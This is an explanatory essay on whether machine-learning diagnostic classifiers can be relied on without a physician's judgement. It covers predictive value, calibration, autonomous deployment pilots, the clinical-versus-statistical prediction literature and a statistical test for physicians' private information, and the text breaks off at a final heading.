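# Whether machine-learning diagnostic classifiers can be trusted when no physician judges the case

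## What a diagnostic classifier does and where a physician's judgement can be missing

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that turns a patient's recorded data into the name of a disease or a probability of disease. The data may be a list of symptoms and test results, an image such as a mammogram, or a written account of the case. Diagnostic software dates from the 1970s. Early programs such as MYCIN used rules that people wrote by hand, and they faded from use. *Meeting the Moment*, a US National Academy of Medicine paper on diagnostic AI, attributes this partly to rules that could not cover every case and partly to the long lists of information that clinicians had to retype. Developers of a machine-learning classifier supply past cases with known diagnoses instead of writing rules, and a fitting procedure finds the patterns that connect the data to the diagnoses.

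Most diagnostic classifiers provide advice to a physician, who then decides. A few now settle all or part of a case without a physician looking at it. Whether anyone should rely on them in that role depends on their accuracy, which a single percentage cannot express, and on what a physician would have added. The physician's contribution is hard to isolate because physicians have usually shaped the classifier long before it is used.

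### From past cases to an action

ADNEX, for example, is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers fitted it to data on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012. The data the model receives about each patient are its features. Each past case also has a label, here benign or malignant. The method used to determine the label is the reference standard, which for a tumour is typically a laboratory examination of the tissue. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs for the past cases come close to their labels.

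The fitted model produces a score for each new patient, usually a probability. Before the score can guide treatment, somebody has to pick a threshold and decide what to do above and below it. With ADNEX, patients above the threshold get advanced surgery and those below it get conservative surgery.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that this threshold is a medical choice and that no statistical formula should set it. The usual threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one on a woman who has cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range anywhere from 5% (up to nineteen unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (up to three for every two cancers). So two hospitals could run the same software, get the same score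 of 20% for the same woman, and make different decisions about surgery without either misusing the software.

Classifiers differ widely in their input. Alpern, Scott, Balamuth and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, built a model on structured data, meaning entries with a fixed place in the electronic record. It estimates the chance that a child in an emergency department will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 48 hours. Its features come from the first four hours of care and include vital signs adjusted for age and markers of chronic illness. An image model takes the picture itself, so nobody has to describe what it shows first, but somebody still has to decide to take the picture.

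A language model takes free text, so in principle it can use information that has no column in a database, such as how a patient described the pain, provided that someone wrote it down. Some of these systems can also choose which test to order next. Microsoft's MAI-DxO did this under simulated conditions in the study covered by International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Another system, MIRA, questions patients, orders tests and prescribes inside a sandboxed copy of a hospital record system. Its patients were also programs, and according to Huxiu's *自主医疗AI智能体MIRA实现端到端诊疗闭环，诊断准确率优于人类医师* (2026), their answers matched the original medical records more than 99% of the time. This is a sensible precaution against flattering results, but it also means that MIRA could obtain almost no information about a patient that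 hospital staff had not already recorded.

### Why the same accuracy means different things in different clinics

A hypothetical classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning it flags 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. It tests 10,000 patients in each of two places, one where 2% of patients have the disease and one where 20% do.

| | 2% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
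|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 180 | 1,800 |
| Ill, cleared | 20 | 200 |
| Healthy, flagged | 980 | 800 |
| Healthy, cleared | 8,820 | 7,200 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 180 of 1,160 (15.5%) | 1,800 of 2,600 (69%) |
| Share of cleared patients who are ill | 20 of 8,840 (0.2%) | 200 of 7,400 (2.7%) |

The share of flagged patients who are ill is the positive predictive value. As a formula, it is

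sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease. A patient who has just received a flag wants to know this number, since sensitivity only describes people already known to be ill. And it moves from 15.5% to 69% with no change whatever in the software.

The effect is stronger for rarer diseases. The children's sepsis model, set to catch 90% of cases, correctly rules out sepsis in 80.7% of the children who will not develop it. But only 0.37% of the visits in its test data led to sepsis, so there is one true case in every 59 alerts, according to a summary by the research network behind the study (PECARN).

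The last row of the table shows that where disease is rare, a patient whom the classifier clears is very probably healthy, so a tool that is poor at confirming a disease can still be useful for ruling it out. This calls for some caution, because cleared patients are probably healthy mostly because so few patients are ill in the first place. In the clinic where 2% of patients are ill, a program that cleared everybody would be right 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the classifier, but it would miss every ill patient.

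Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, but the most widely reported measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Because only the ranking matters, Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. In their view, there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

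Dividing by 100 destroys calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 30% risk turn out to have the disease. Calibration can also fail without anyone tampering with the numbers, as in the two clinics. Suppose the developers work in the 20% clinic and have the software report "69% likely" for each flagged patient. That figure is correct there, but in the 2% clinic only 15.5% of flagged patients are ill. The stated probability is then more than four times too high, even though sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are unchanged.

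ADNEX itself erred in the opposite direction, though less severely. Among 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. It still ranked patients well by risk, and at the 10% threshold it flagged 414 of the 434 cancers, along with 164 of the 460 benign tumours.

Van Calster and colleagues assess whether ADNEX is worth using by calculating its net benefit, which is the number of true positives per patient minus the number of false positives per patient, with each false positive given a weight set by the threshold (here, one ninth). ADNEX scores 0.44, while giving every woman advanced surgery scores 0.43 by the same calculation. The difference is much smaller than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest, largely because almost half of these women had cancer and the 10% threshold already favours operating. Such calculations are uncommon. *A Critical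 Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* found that studies of tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children rely mainly on AUROC and seldom assess clinical utility.

### Three places for a physician's judgement

Clinical judgement is a physician's overall assessment of a patient, including what the physician saw, heard or suspected but never wrote down. When people talk about AI diagnosing "without a doctor", they usually mean that no physician makes the final decision. But judgement can also be present or absent in the features the classifier uses and the labels it learns from.

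A classifier's features can depend on a clinician's judgement. One of the stronger predictors in the children's sepsis model is the Emergency Severity Index, a triage category that staff assign according to how urgent the case looks. Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* cautions that some of the model's predictors may reflect clinicians' judgement as well as physiology. Some classifiers include a clinician's input by design. Cognoa's autism aid, which *Meeting the Moment* describes, combines a parent's questionnaire and videos of the child with a short questionnaire that a clinician fills in. By contrast, an app that works from a phone camera and a form has no features that come from a clinician.

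Labels are easier to overlook because they are no longer visible after training. Sepsis has no gold-standard test, so *Predicting sepsis treatment decisions in the paediatric emergency department using machine learning* uses treatment as the label, meaning whether the child received antibiotics or resuscitative care. A model trained on this label learns to predict what doctors do. If doctors tend to miss sepsis in a certain kind of child, a model that scores perfectly on this label will miss it in the same children.

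A similar problem arises when the label is an expert's reading of the same image that the classifier receives. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth, cites a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. The label missed nearly three quarters of the disease found by histopathology. A classifier that always agreed with this label would miss the same disease, but its published results would look perfect.

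A system can therefore make the final decision without a physician and still depend on clinicians for its features and labels. If a hospital let the sepsis model act alone but kept its triage staff, human judgement would still enter every case through the triage category. If the hospital then automated triage as well, the triage category, one of the model's better inputs, would mean something different, and the published accuracy would no longer describe the system in use. Most evidence about autonomous systems concerns cases where no physician reviewed the output, which is a much weaker condition than no clinician having judged the patient.

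### From advice to autonomy

In advisory use, a clinician sees the output and makes the decision. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if, among other conditions, it lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and not rely primarily on it, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Software for patients gets no such exemption. Under the US regulator's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it falls under existing device policies if it meets the definition of a device. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians exercise independent judgement, but whether they do is an empirical question, and a statute cannot guarantee it.

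A middle arrangement sends only some cases to a clinician. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol call this case allocation. AI handles some cases entirely, a radiologist handles others, and both handle the rest. A working example in breast screening is software from the Berlin company Vara, which reports clearly normal mammograms by itself and passes all the others to radiologists. Vara announced its European certification in September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). Prevalence is low in screening, so this is the ruling-out use that the table favours. The weakness is that the classifier itself allocates the cases, so no radiologist will see a cancer that it confidently classifies as normal.

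In autonomous use the output settles the diagnosis or the next step and no clinician reviews that case. Software that screens for diabetic eye disease already works this way. Utah has approved a one-year pilot that moves towards it in stages. An app from the company Nolla Health scans the user's face, grades the acne and picks one of eight treatments. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) gives the schedule:

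- Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy.
- The next 400 patients' prescriptions go straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor looks at them weekly, afterwards.
- From then on a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions, once a month.

The doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it only in the first stage. Later reviews may reveal a pattern of errors, but they come too late for the individual patient. The pilot runs "without direct human oversight" according to TechSpot's headline, and "under physician oversight" according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on the stage.

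Software classed as "autonomous" can still require a physician's judgement. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which classifies AI for US doctors' billing codes, has three autonomous levels. At Level I, a physician must still accept or reject each recommendation, so the software is in effect advisory. Level II leaves a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a physician steps in.

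### Trust as justified reliance

For deciding whether to act on a classifier's output, it is more useful to define trust as justified reliance than as the feeling of confidence that surveys often measure. Reliance is justified when there is good reason to act on the output for a stated task, in a stated population, under a stated arrangement. If any of these changes, the reasons may no longer hold.

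The task matters because some errors do more harm than others. In the 2% clinic, a flagged patient has a 15.5% chance of disease, which is ample reason for a cheap, harmless second test but a poor reason to begin a toxic treatment. The population matters because a flagged patient in the other clinic has a 69% chance of disease. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models for cancer clinicians, applies a similar rule that a model with a high AUROC but poor calibration and no net benefit is not ready for use.

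Software from the company Vara was used in a study of 461,818 women, in which screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 under the standard two readers. This is strong evidence for using AI alongside radiologists. But a radiologist was still responsible for reviewing the mammograms, so the study did not test leaving the ones the software clears unread. The newly certified autonomous use needs its own evidence. Vara plans to monitor each site to try to collect some, and to suspend autonomous reading if safety measures drift out of range.

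The question "Can it be trusted?" therefore has no single answer, even for one piece of software. An accuracy figure, even one carefully matched to the task and the patients, also doesn't show whether a physician in the room would have caught the classifier's errors.

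## The argument that symptom and test data leave out clinical expertise

The case for keeping a physician in the room usually starts with what the physician can see there. A patient may be grey in the face or oddly quiet, while the classifier receives only what somebody entered in the record. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Physicians use information about the patient that nobody has recorded (private information).
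2. This information bears on the diagnosis.
3. No model could recover it from the features.
4. Physicians use it well enough to improve decisions.
5. Therefore a classifier without it should not decide alone.

Each premise can be true while the next is false. The first two are the easiest to support.

### A broken leg and a sick newborn

The best-known example supporting this argument comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, even though he championed statistical prediction. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he describes a formula that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Somebody then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare in the past data, but nobody sensible would keep to it, since anyone can see that this one fact outweighs all the others.

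A medical version might be a patient with a persistent cough who mentions on the way out that he keeps pigeons, which can inflame the lungs. Few people would object to a physician acting on this, because the fact is clear once mentioned and its effect is well understood.

The case is harder when a patient looks ill but every result is normal, because the physician has no such fact to point to. These impressions are sometimes right. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect a life-threatening infection before the infant's blood tests turned positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. By asking them about particular incidents, researchers identified a range of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. But interviews about remembered incidents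 don't show how often the nurses worried about a healthy infant.

In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025) measured how well physicians' first impressions identified bacterial infection in 444 patients who came to a Swiss emergency department with signs of infection and abnormal vital signs. After a short first look, and before any blood results or scans, the attending physician rated the likelihood of a bacterial infection from 0 to 10. These ratings had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for C-reactive protein, a standard blood marker of inflammation, and 0.65 for an early-warning score based on vital signs.

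This is good evidence that a physician's first impression is relevant to the diagnosis. It is weaker evidence about information that only the physician has, because the physicians also knew the vital signs and the history that the triage nurse had taken. They were also compared only with single blood markers and simple scores. A classifier that combined all the recorded data might have done better than any of them.

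### Whether the record could hold it after all

The argument holds only if physicians have information that helps predict the disease even when all the features are known. Suppose 100 patients have identical entries in the record and 10 of them are ill. Any classifier that uses only those entries must give all 100 the same probability, and the most accurate one is 10%. If a physician sees them and worries about 12, of whom 6 turn out to be ill, the risk is 50% among those 12 and about 4.5% (4 of 88) among the rest. In symbols, with D for the disease, x for the features and z for the physician's private information, P(D | x, z) differs from P(D | x). More training cases or a better model would not capture this difference, because z is not in the input. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of such a difference among emergency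 patients with bleeding in the gut.

But z is missing only until somebody writes it down. The researchers who interviewed the neonatal nurses turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses, and a cue that can be taught can usually be recorded on a form. Family doctors' hunches about sick children also go with signs that can be put into words. In the Flemish study *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), the feeling that something was wrong was associated with drowsiness, a child who did not laugh, abnormal breathing, weight loss and convulsions, and most strongly with parents' concern that this illness was unlike earlier ones.

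A larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, tested whether gut feeling adds anything to such signs. In it, 518 clinicians assessed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Gut feeling made clinicians more likely to prescribe antibiotics and to refer the child to hospital. But once the researchers allowed for the recorded symptoms and signs, gut feeling no longer predicted which children would deteriorate or go into hospital. The third premise therefore looks doubtful for these illnesses.

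The recorded signs included pallor, crackles in the chest and the drawing-in of the chest wall with each breath, and a clinician had to examine the child to find them. So the study suggests that a good record can replace a clinician's hunch, but it gives no reason to think that a phone questionnaire could.

Free-text notes can add clinical impressions to a record. Brann, Sterling and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, trained a sepsis model on triage nurses' written notes as well as the usual clinical data, from about 1.06 million emergency visits. If a nurse types "looks unwell", that impression becomes an input to the model. Whether the third premise is true therefore depends on the particular system and form, and can change when a hospital redesigns its triage screen.

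### Sixty-three studies to eight

The main objection is to the argument's fourth premise. In his 1954 book, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical rules. The outcomes ranged from academic success to reoffending. The rules used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every study.

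William Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 such comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. According to Kahneman and Klein, the statistical method was superior in 63 studies, the clinicians were superior in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. The statistical method had some of its largest advantages in diagnosing throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders. Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which counts against the view that the physician's advantage comes from the interview. However, Grove and Meehl (1996) suggested that the eight exceptions arose partly by chance and partly because the clinicians had more data than the formula, so extra information may sometimes have helped.

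These counts weaken the argument less than they seem to, for two reasons. First, they measure overall accuracy, which treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equal mistakes. Second, and more importantly, they compare a clinician alone with a formula alone. A physician who is worse than the classifier on average might still improve its decisions by correcting a few of them, so the fourth premise could be true even if the classifier does better in that comparison. Alur and colleagues make this point when they ask whether human judgement can improve the best feasible algorithm, regardless of which performs better on average.

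In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accepted that a clinician could gain an advantage by spotting rare facts of the broken-leg kind. But clinicians who saw the formula's answer and could depart from it tended to do worse than the formula alone, because they found too many exceptions and more of their corrections were wrong than right.

### How knowing more can lead to worse predictions

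A clinician who has more information than a classifier can still predict less accurately, partly because people judge inconsistently. In a study by Lewis Goldberg (1970), 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements to estimate how much weight that clinician gave each of the 11 test scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgements they were fitted to. The models contained no medical knowledge beyond the clinicians' own, and their only advantage was applying the same weights every time.

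Goldberg's clinicians saw only the test profiles, so private information could not explain their departures from their own rules. A physician at the bedside may depart from a rule after noticing something about the patient, but also because of tiredness or the memory of the last patient. The physician will have trouble telling these causes apart because, as Kahneman and Klein argue, correct and faulty intuitions feel the same.

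Letting a physician make exceptions can reduce accuracy even when the physician knows something useful. For example, a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers might be right for 900 of 1,000 patients. A physician overrides it for 80 of the 1,000, rightly for 20 and wrongly for 60. The physician does know something, because the classifier's error rate among those 80 is 25%, compared with 10% overall. But the overrides reduce the number of correct answers from 900 to 860.

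If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are right. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, whatever prompts the override must be more than nine times as likely to occur when the classifier is wrong as when it is right. For one that is right 99% of the time, it must be more than 99 times as likely. A physician therefore needs stronger evidence to override a more accurate classifier. A broken leg easily provides such evidence, but a vague sense of unease probably does not.

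Errors are seldom equally bad, however, so even a hunch that is usually wrong can be worth acting on. The Flemish doctors had judged 3,369 children not to be seriously ill, and six of them were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. Acting on gut feeling could have caught two of the six, with 44 false alarms. Accepting 22 unnecessary referrals to catch one child with a dangerous infection may well be worthwhile, even though the equal-errors rule would have had the doctors ignore every hunch because only 2 in 46 were right. There were very few missed cases (the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 4% to 100%), and the hunches were compared with the doctors' own assessments, not with a classifier. Still, the example shows why counting right and wrong answers isn't enough to judge whether physicians use their knowledge well enough.

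### When a hunch deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, and Klein spent his studying experts such as fire commanders who make good decisions fast. They expected to disagree about when intuition deserves trust and found that they mostly did not. In their account, skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something from memory, much as one notices that a friend is tired. Two conditions follow:

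- The environment has to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what one can observe and what happens next.
- The person has to have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Kahneman and Klein think medicine offers fairly valid cues on the whole, but they expect any one professional to be skilled at some tasks and not others. The Swiss emergency study fits this well. The same physicians who judged bacterial infection so accurately also judged whether patients had a more than 50% chance of dying within 30 days. They said yes for 82 patients, of whom 16 (about 20%) died. They also missed 12 of the 28 deaths among patients for whom they gave an answer. An emergency physician probably learns within a day or two whether an infection was bacterial, but may never hear about a death three weeks later.

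Practice seems to matter for hunches about sick children too. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, the feeling that a feverish child was seriously ill was of limited use in predicting serious bacterial infection, and was less useful when it came from trainees than from senior doctors. If only six in 3,369 apparently mild cases turn out to be serious, family doctors have little chance to practise. This may be why they can overlook even textbook signs. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* describes primary care clinicians who failed to recognise serious illness in children with fever and a purple rash, and some who did not know that a child with diarrhoea could still have sepsis.

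Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician with a reputation for sensing which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted, and each case must have made him more confident.

On this view, Grove's counts come mainly from noisy tasks with weak cues, where a statistical rule has the advantage because it detects weak patterns and applies them consistently. Kahneman and Klein point out that this literature contains no clear case of clinicians missing a highly valid cue that a formula used. Their conditions for relying on an algorithm include confidence that its list of variables is adequate, a reliable measure of the outcome, and a low risk that changing circumstances will make it obsolete. Sepsis in children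 has no gold-standard test, which makes the second condition hard to meet.

So for Kahneman and Klein, whether the fourth premise holds depends on the diagnosis and on how the physician learned to make it. This seems the most defensible position on the evidence, although it is inconvenient for a regulator who wants one rule for a whole class of software.

### Diagnosis as interpretation

Another reply is that the statistical literature misdescribes the physician's job. Kudina and de Boer (2021), in *Co-designing diagnosis*, argue that physicians do more than sort finished data into categories. They build on the philosopher Drew Leder, who compared diagnosis to reading four texts together: the patient's bodily experience, the story that emerges between patient and doctor, the findings of the examination, and the graphs and numbers from instruments. Doctors form a provisional idea, use it to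 decide what to ask or examine next, and revise it in light of what they learn. A classifier that takes test results and a symptom list receives the instrument data but only a thin summary of the other three texts.

This strengthens the third premise. If the data leave out a process of asking and revising, a hospital cannot supply it by adding a box to a form. It also changes what "bias" means. Kudina and de Boer draw on Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher of interpretation, who argued that nobody can begin to understand anything without some prior expectation. A doctor who approached each patient with no expectations would not know what to ask.

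Expectations can make doctors miss things, as Kudina and de Boer's opening example shows. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and 83% of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. Most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Classifiers can also use information that doctors overlook. In research on skin lesions that Kudina and de Boer cite, an image classifier had drawn on sun damage around the blemish, while doctors tended to look only at the blemish. When the researchers taught medical trainees to look at the surrounding skin, the trainees' accuracy on one type of lesion rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

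The interpretive view is a persuasive description of how doctors work, but that alone does not show that working this way finds more disease. If the back-and-forth with the patient helps doctors detect appendicitis, they should miss fewer cases, and the fourth premise can be tested in the same way as before. The view is stronger when part of the task is to establish what the patient's problem is, because no label exists until somebody has done so. It is a weaker objection to software that chooses its own questions, as MIRA does, than to a classifier with a fixed list of inputs.

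Kudina and de Boer want doctors to treat a machine's output as one more opinion to discuss with colleagues before acting on it. They do not conclude that machines should stay out of diagnosis. They worry that the patient's own account will be overlooked, especially when the patient is not good at volunteering it.

### What the premises leave open

Even if all four premises hold for some disease, whether the classifier should ever decide alone still depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose that, of every 100 ill patients, a classifier alone finds 85, the local physician alone finds 75, and the physician checking the classifier's output finds 90, with equally few false alarms each time. The physician's private information raises the classifier's 85 to 90, so a clinic that can afford the check should pay for it. But if a ban on autonomous use makes the clinic give up the software and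 rely on the physician, the clinic will find 10 fewer ill patients in every 100 than the classifier would alone. Where there is no physician, the choice is between 85 and however many get diagnosed some other way, which could be close to none.

The argument therefore holds only if a physician who would improve on the classifier is available soon enough and at a cost that the improvement justifies. This is plausible in a well-staffed hospital but often false where waiting lists are long.

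The premises also don't establish that a physician has to supply the missing information. In the Flemish study the strongest contextual sign came from parents, and in the neonatal unit the observers were nurses. If the problem is that the classifier lacks what these people noticed, one remedy is to record their observations and add them to its input. This does not require a physician to make the final decision. Kahneman and Klein insist on human supervision of algorithms, by which they mean continuous monitoring of how well the algorithm performs and whether conditions have changed. A hospital could do this properly without a physician judging each case.

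## Testing whether physicians know something the data do not show

Comparing physicians' accuracy with a classifier's can give the wrong answer about whether physicians have private information. Suppose that 200 patients have identical records and 20 of them are ill. A physician sees all 200 and flags 40, of whom 12 are ill. The physician has made 36 errors (28 false alarms and 8 missed cases) and is less accurate than a rule that calls every patient healthy, which makes only 20.

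Yet 30% of the flagged patients are ill (12 of 40), compared with 5% of the others (8 of 160). Luck is very unlikely to produce a gap this large, so the physician almost certainly has private information. If the clinic can afford 40 follow-up tests and uses them on the flagged patients, it will find 12 of the 20 patients who are ill. A classifier would have to pick 40 patients at random and would find about 4 of the 20.

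The physician's errors come from treating a 30% risk as a diagnosis. The flag improves on the record if the clinic reads it as a probability instead. The Brier score, or mean squared error, averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), so lower is better. Giving all 200 patients a 10% risk scores 0.09, while giving the flagged patients 30% and the others 5% scores 0.08.

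### Swapping the physician's predictions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this reasoning into a statistical test. The hypothesis they try to reject is that the physician adds nothing to the record:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Here Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the physician's prediction, X is the set of features, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The formula means that among patients with the same features, the physician's prediction gives no information about who is ill. If that were true of the 200 patients, about 4 of the 40 flagged patients would be ill, but 12 are.

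Hospitals rarely have 200 patients with identical records, so the test, ExpertTest, works with pairs:

1. Pair up patients whose features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the physician's actual predictions for these patients.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the physician's two predictions. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.
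5. Find the share of these shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the real predictions, breaking ties at random.

If the physician knows nothing beyond the record, it is a matter of chance which of two patients with identical records got the flag, and the shuffled predictions should do as well as the real ones. If almost none of the shuffled predictions do as well, the physician was probably using something outside the record. The share in the last step is in effect the p-value.

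When predictions and outcomes are both yes or no, most pairs don't affect the result. A swap changes the number of errors only if one patient was ill, the other was healthy, and the physician flagged just one of them. It adds a missed case and a false alarm if the physician flagged the ill patient, and removes one of each if the physician flagged the healthy one. The result therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind there are, and is the same no matter how much worse one considers a missed case than a false alarm.

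A positive result applies to every model that uses the same features, including models not yet built. A negative result is harder to interpret, since it may only mean that there were too few useful pairs. The test is also less reliable when the paired patients' records are similar but not identical, because the physician may be responding to a recorded difference.

### Patients with bleeding in the gut

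Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 people who came to the emergency departments of a US hospital system with acute bleeding in the gut. Guidelines recommend that emergency physicians decide whom to admit using the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which combines nine characteristics, such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient fainted, into a total from 0 to 23. Patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

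The researchers treated each admission as a prediction of a bad outcome, meaning that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days after being sent home. About 42% of patients had such an outcome. The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a given score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
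|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

All three rules are more accurate than the physicians. Following the most accurate rule would send home more than a quarter of the patients who later have a bad outcome, which is another reason not to choose by accuracy.

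ExpertTest, however, found evidence that the physicians' decisions carried information beyond the nine characteristics. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same values for all nine, 44 were informative, meaning that the physicians admitted only one of the two patients and only one had the bad outcome. The patient with the bad outcome was the one admitted in 42 of these pairs and the one sent home in 2. If the decisions had carried no extra information, the split should have been close to even, and 44 flips of a fair coin would produce a split this uneven less than once in a billion tries.

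The physicians may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score does not include them and the hospital's record may not mention them, but a physician can ask. This also shows that the claim is modest, because nine features are a small part of a medical record, and a classifier with an accurate medication list would already have this information.

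The physicians might also have gained an advantage from the exact laboratory values, which the score reduces to a few points. Alur and colleagues checked this by pairing patients on the exact values. The split was then 36 to 6, so rounding does not seem to be the main explanation, although none of these pairs matched perfectly.

A more serious problem is that the hospital cannot observe what would have happened if the physician had decided differently. Suppose a physician tosses a coin to decide which of two identical patients to admit. A specialist examines the admitted patient, finds a bleeding vessel and treats it, which counts as a bad outcome. The other patient goes home, the bleeding stops by itself, and the record shows no bad outcome. ExpertTest counts this pair in the physician's favour, although the physician knew nothing that distinguished the two patients.

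Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is much reduced here because a gastrointestinal specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure, and because the researchers could see which discharged patients came back. But they could see only those who returned to the same hospital system with signs of bleeding. They acknowledge that the test assumes physicians' decisions do not affect the outcome. The 42-to-2 split may therefore overstate what the physicians knew, and we cannot tell from these data by how much.

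### Where a physician's opinion helps

Even if physicians know something the data do not show, a hospital still needs to know for which patients it matters. To find out, Alur and colleagues studied the same bleeding patients again in their 2024 extension. Comparing patients who matched on all nine characteristics helped little, because those characteristics divided 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most of them tiny.

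So they looked for larger groups whose members no model in a chosen family could tell apart. A group S qualifies if, for every model f in the family,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where covariance (Cov) measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small number. Inside such a group, none of the models is much use for predicting who will do badly. If the physician's decisions still go with the outcomes there, the physician is contributing something that the whole family of models lacks.

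The researchers also proved a minimum for this contribution. When α is zero, a simple formula that uses only the physician's prediction has a mean squared error at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² lower than that of any model in the family. For the 200 identical patients, the covariance is 12/200 − (20/200 × 40/200) = 0.04, which guarantees an improvement of at least 0.0064. The actual improvement is 0.01, from 0.09 to 0.08.

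For the bleeding patients, the chosen family consisted of small decision trees, which sort patients using at most three questions in a row. This produced seven groups, and the physicians' decisions remained informative within them. But adding those decisions reduced the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136 in 724 patients set aside for checking, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

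A hospital might do better to ask for the physician's opinion only where it helps. One rule the researchers describe consults the physician in just one of the seven groups and automates 86% of decisions. It catches 97.4% of bad outcomes, compared with 99.7% for the physicians, and admits 53.6% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77.0%. Per 1,000 patients, that is about 10 more missed cases and 136 fewer unnecessary admissions.

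Guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%, so this rule would not be acceptable. Its results probably also overstate how well it performs, because the researchers chose it from 2,187 possible rules by comparing their performance on the same 724 patients. A much more cautious rule automates decisions for only the 7.6% of patients at highest risk and admits all of them. It matches the physicians exactly, since they had also admitted all of those patients.

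The same approach can detect a different kind of expertise. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applied it to chest X-rays of patients who might have a collapsed lung. The algorithms were more accurate than the physicians on average, but physicians' judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. The physicians may have known something that was missing from the image, or they may have seen something in it that the models had failed to learn. In the second case, better software could eventually learn it too.

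### First impressions

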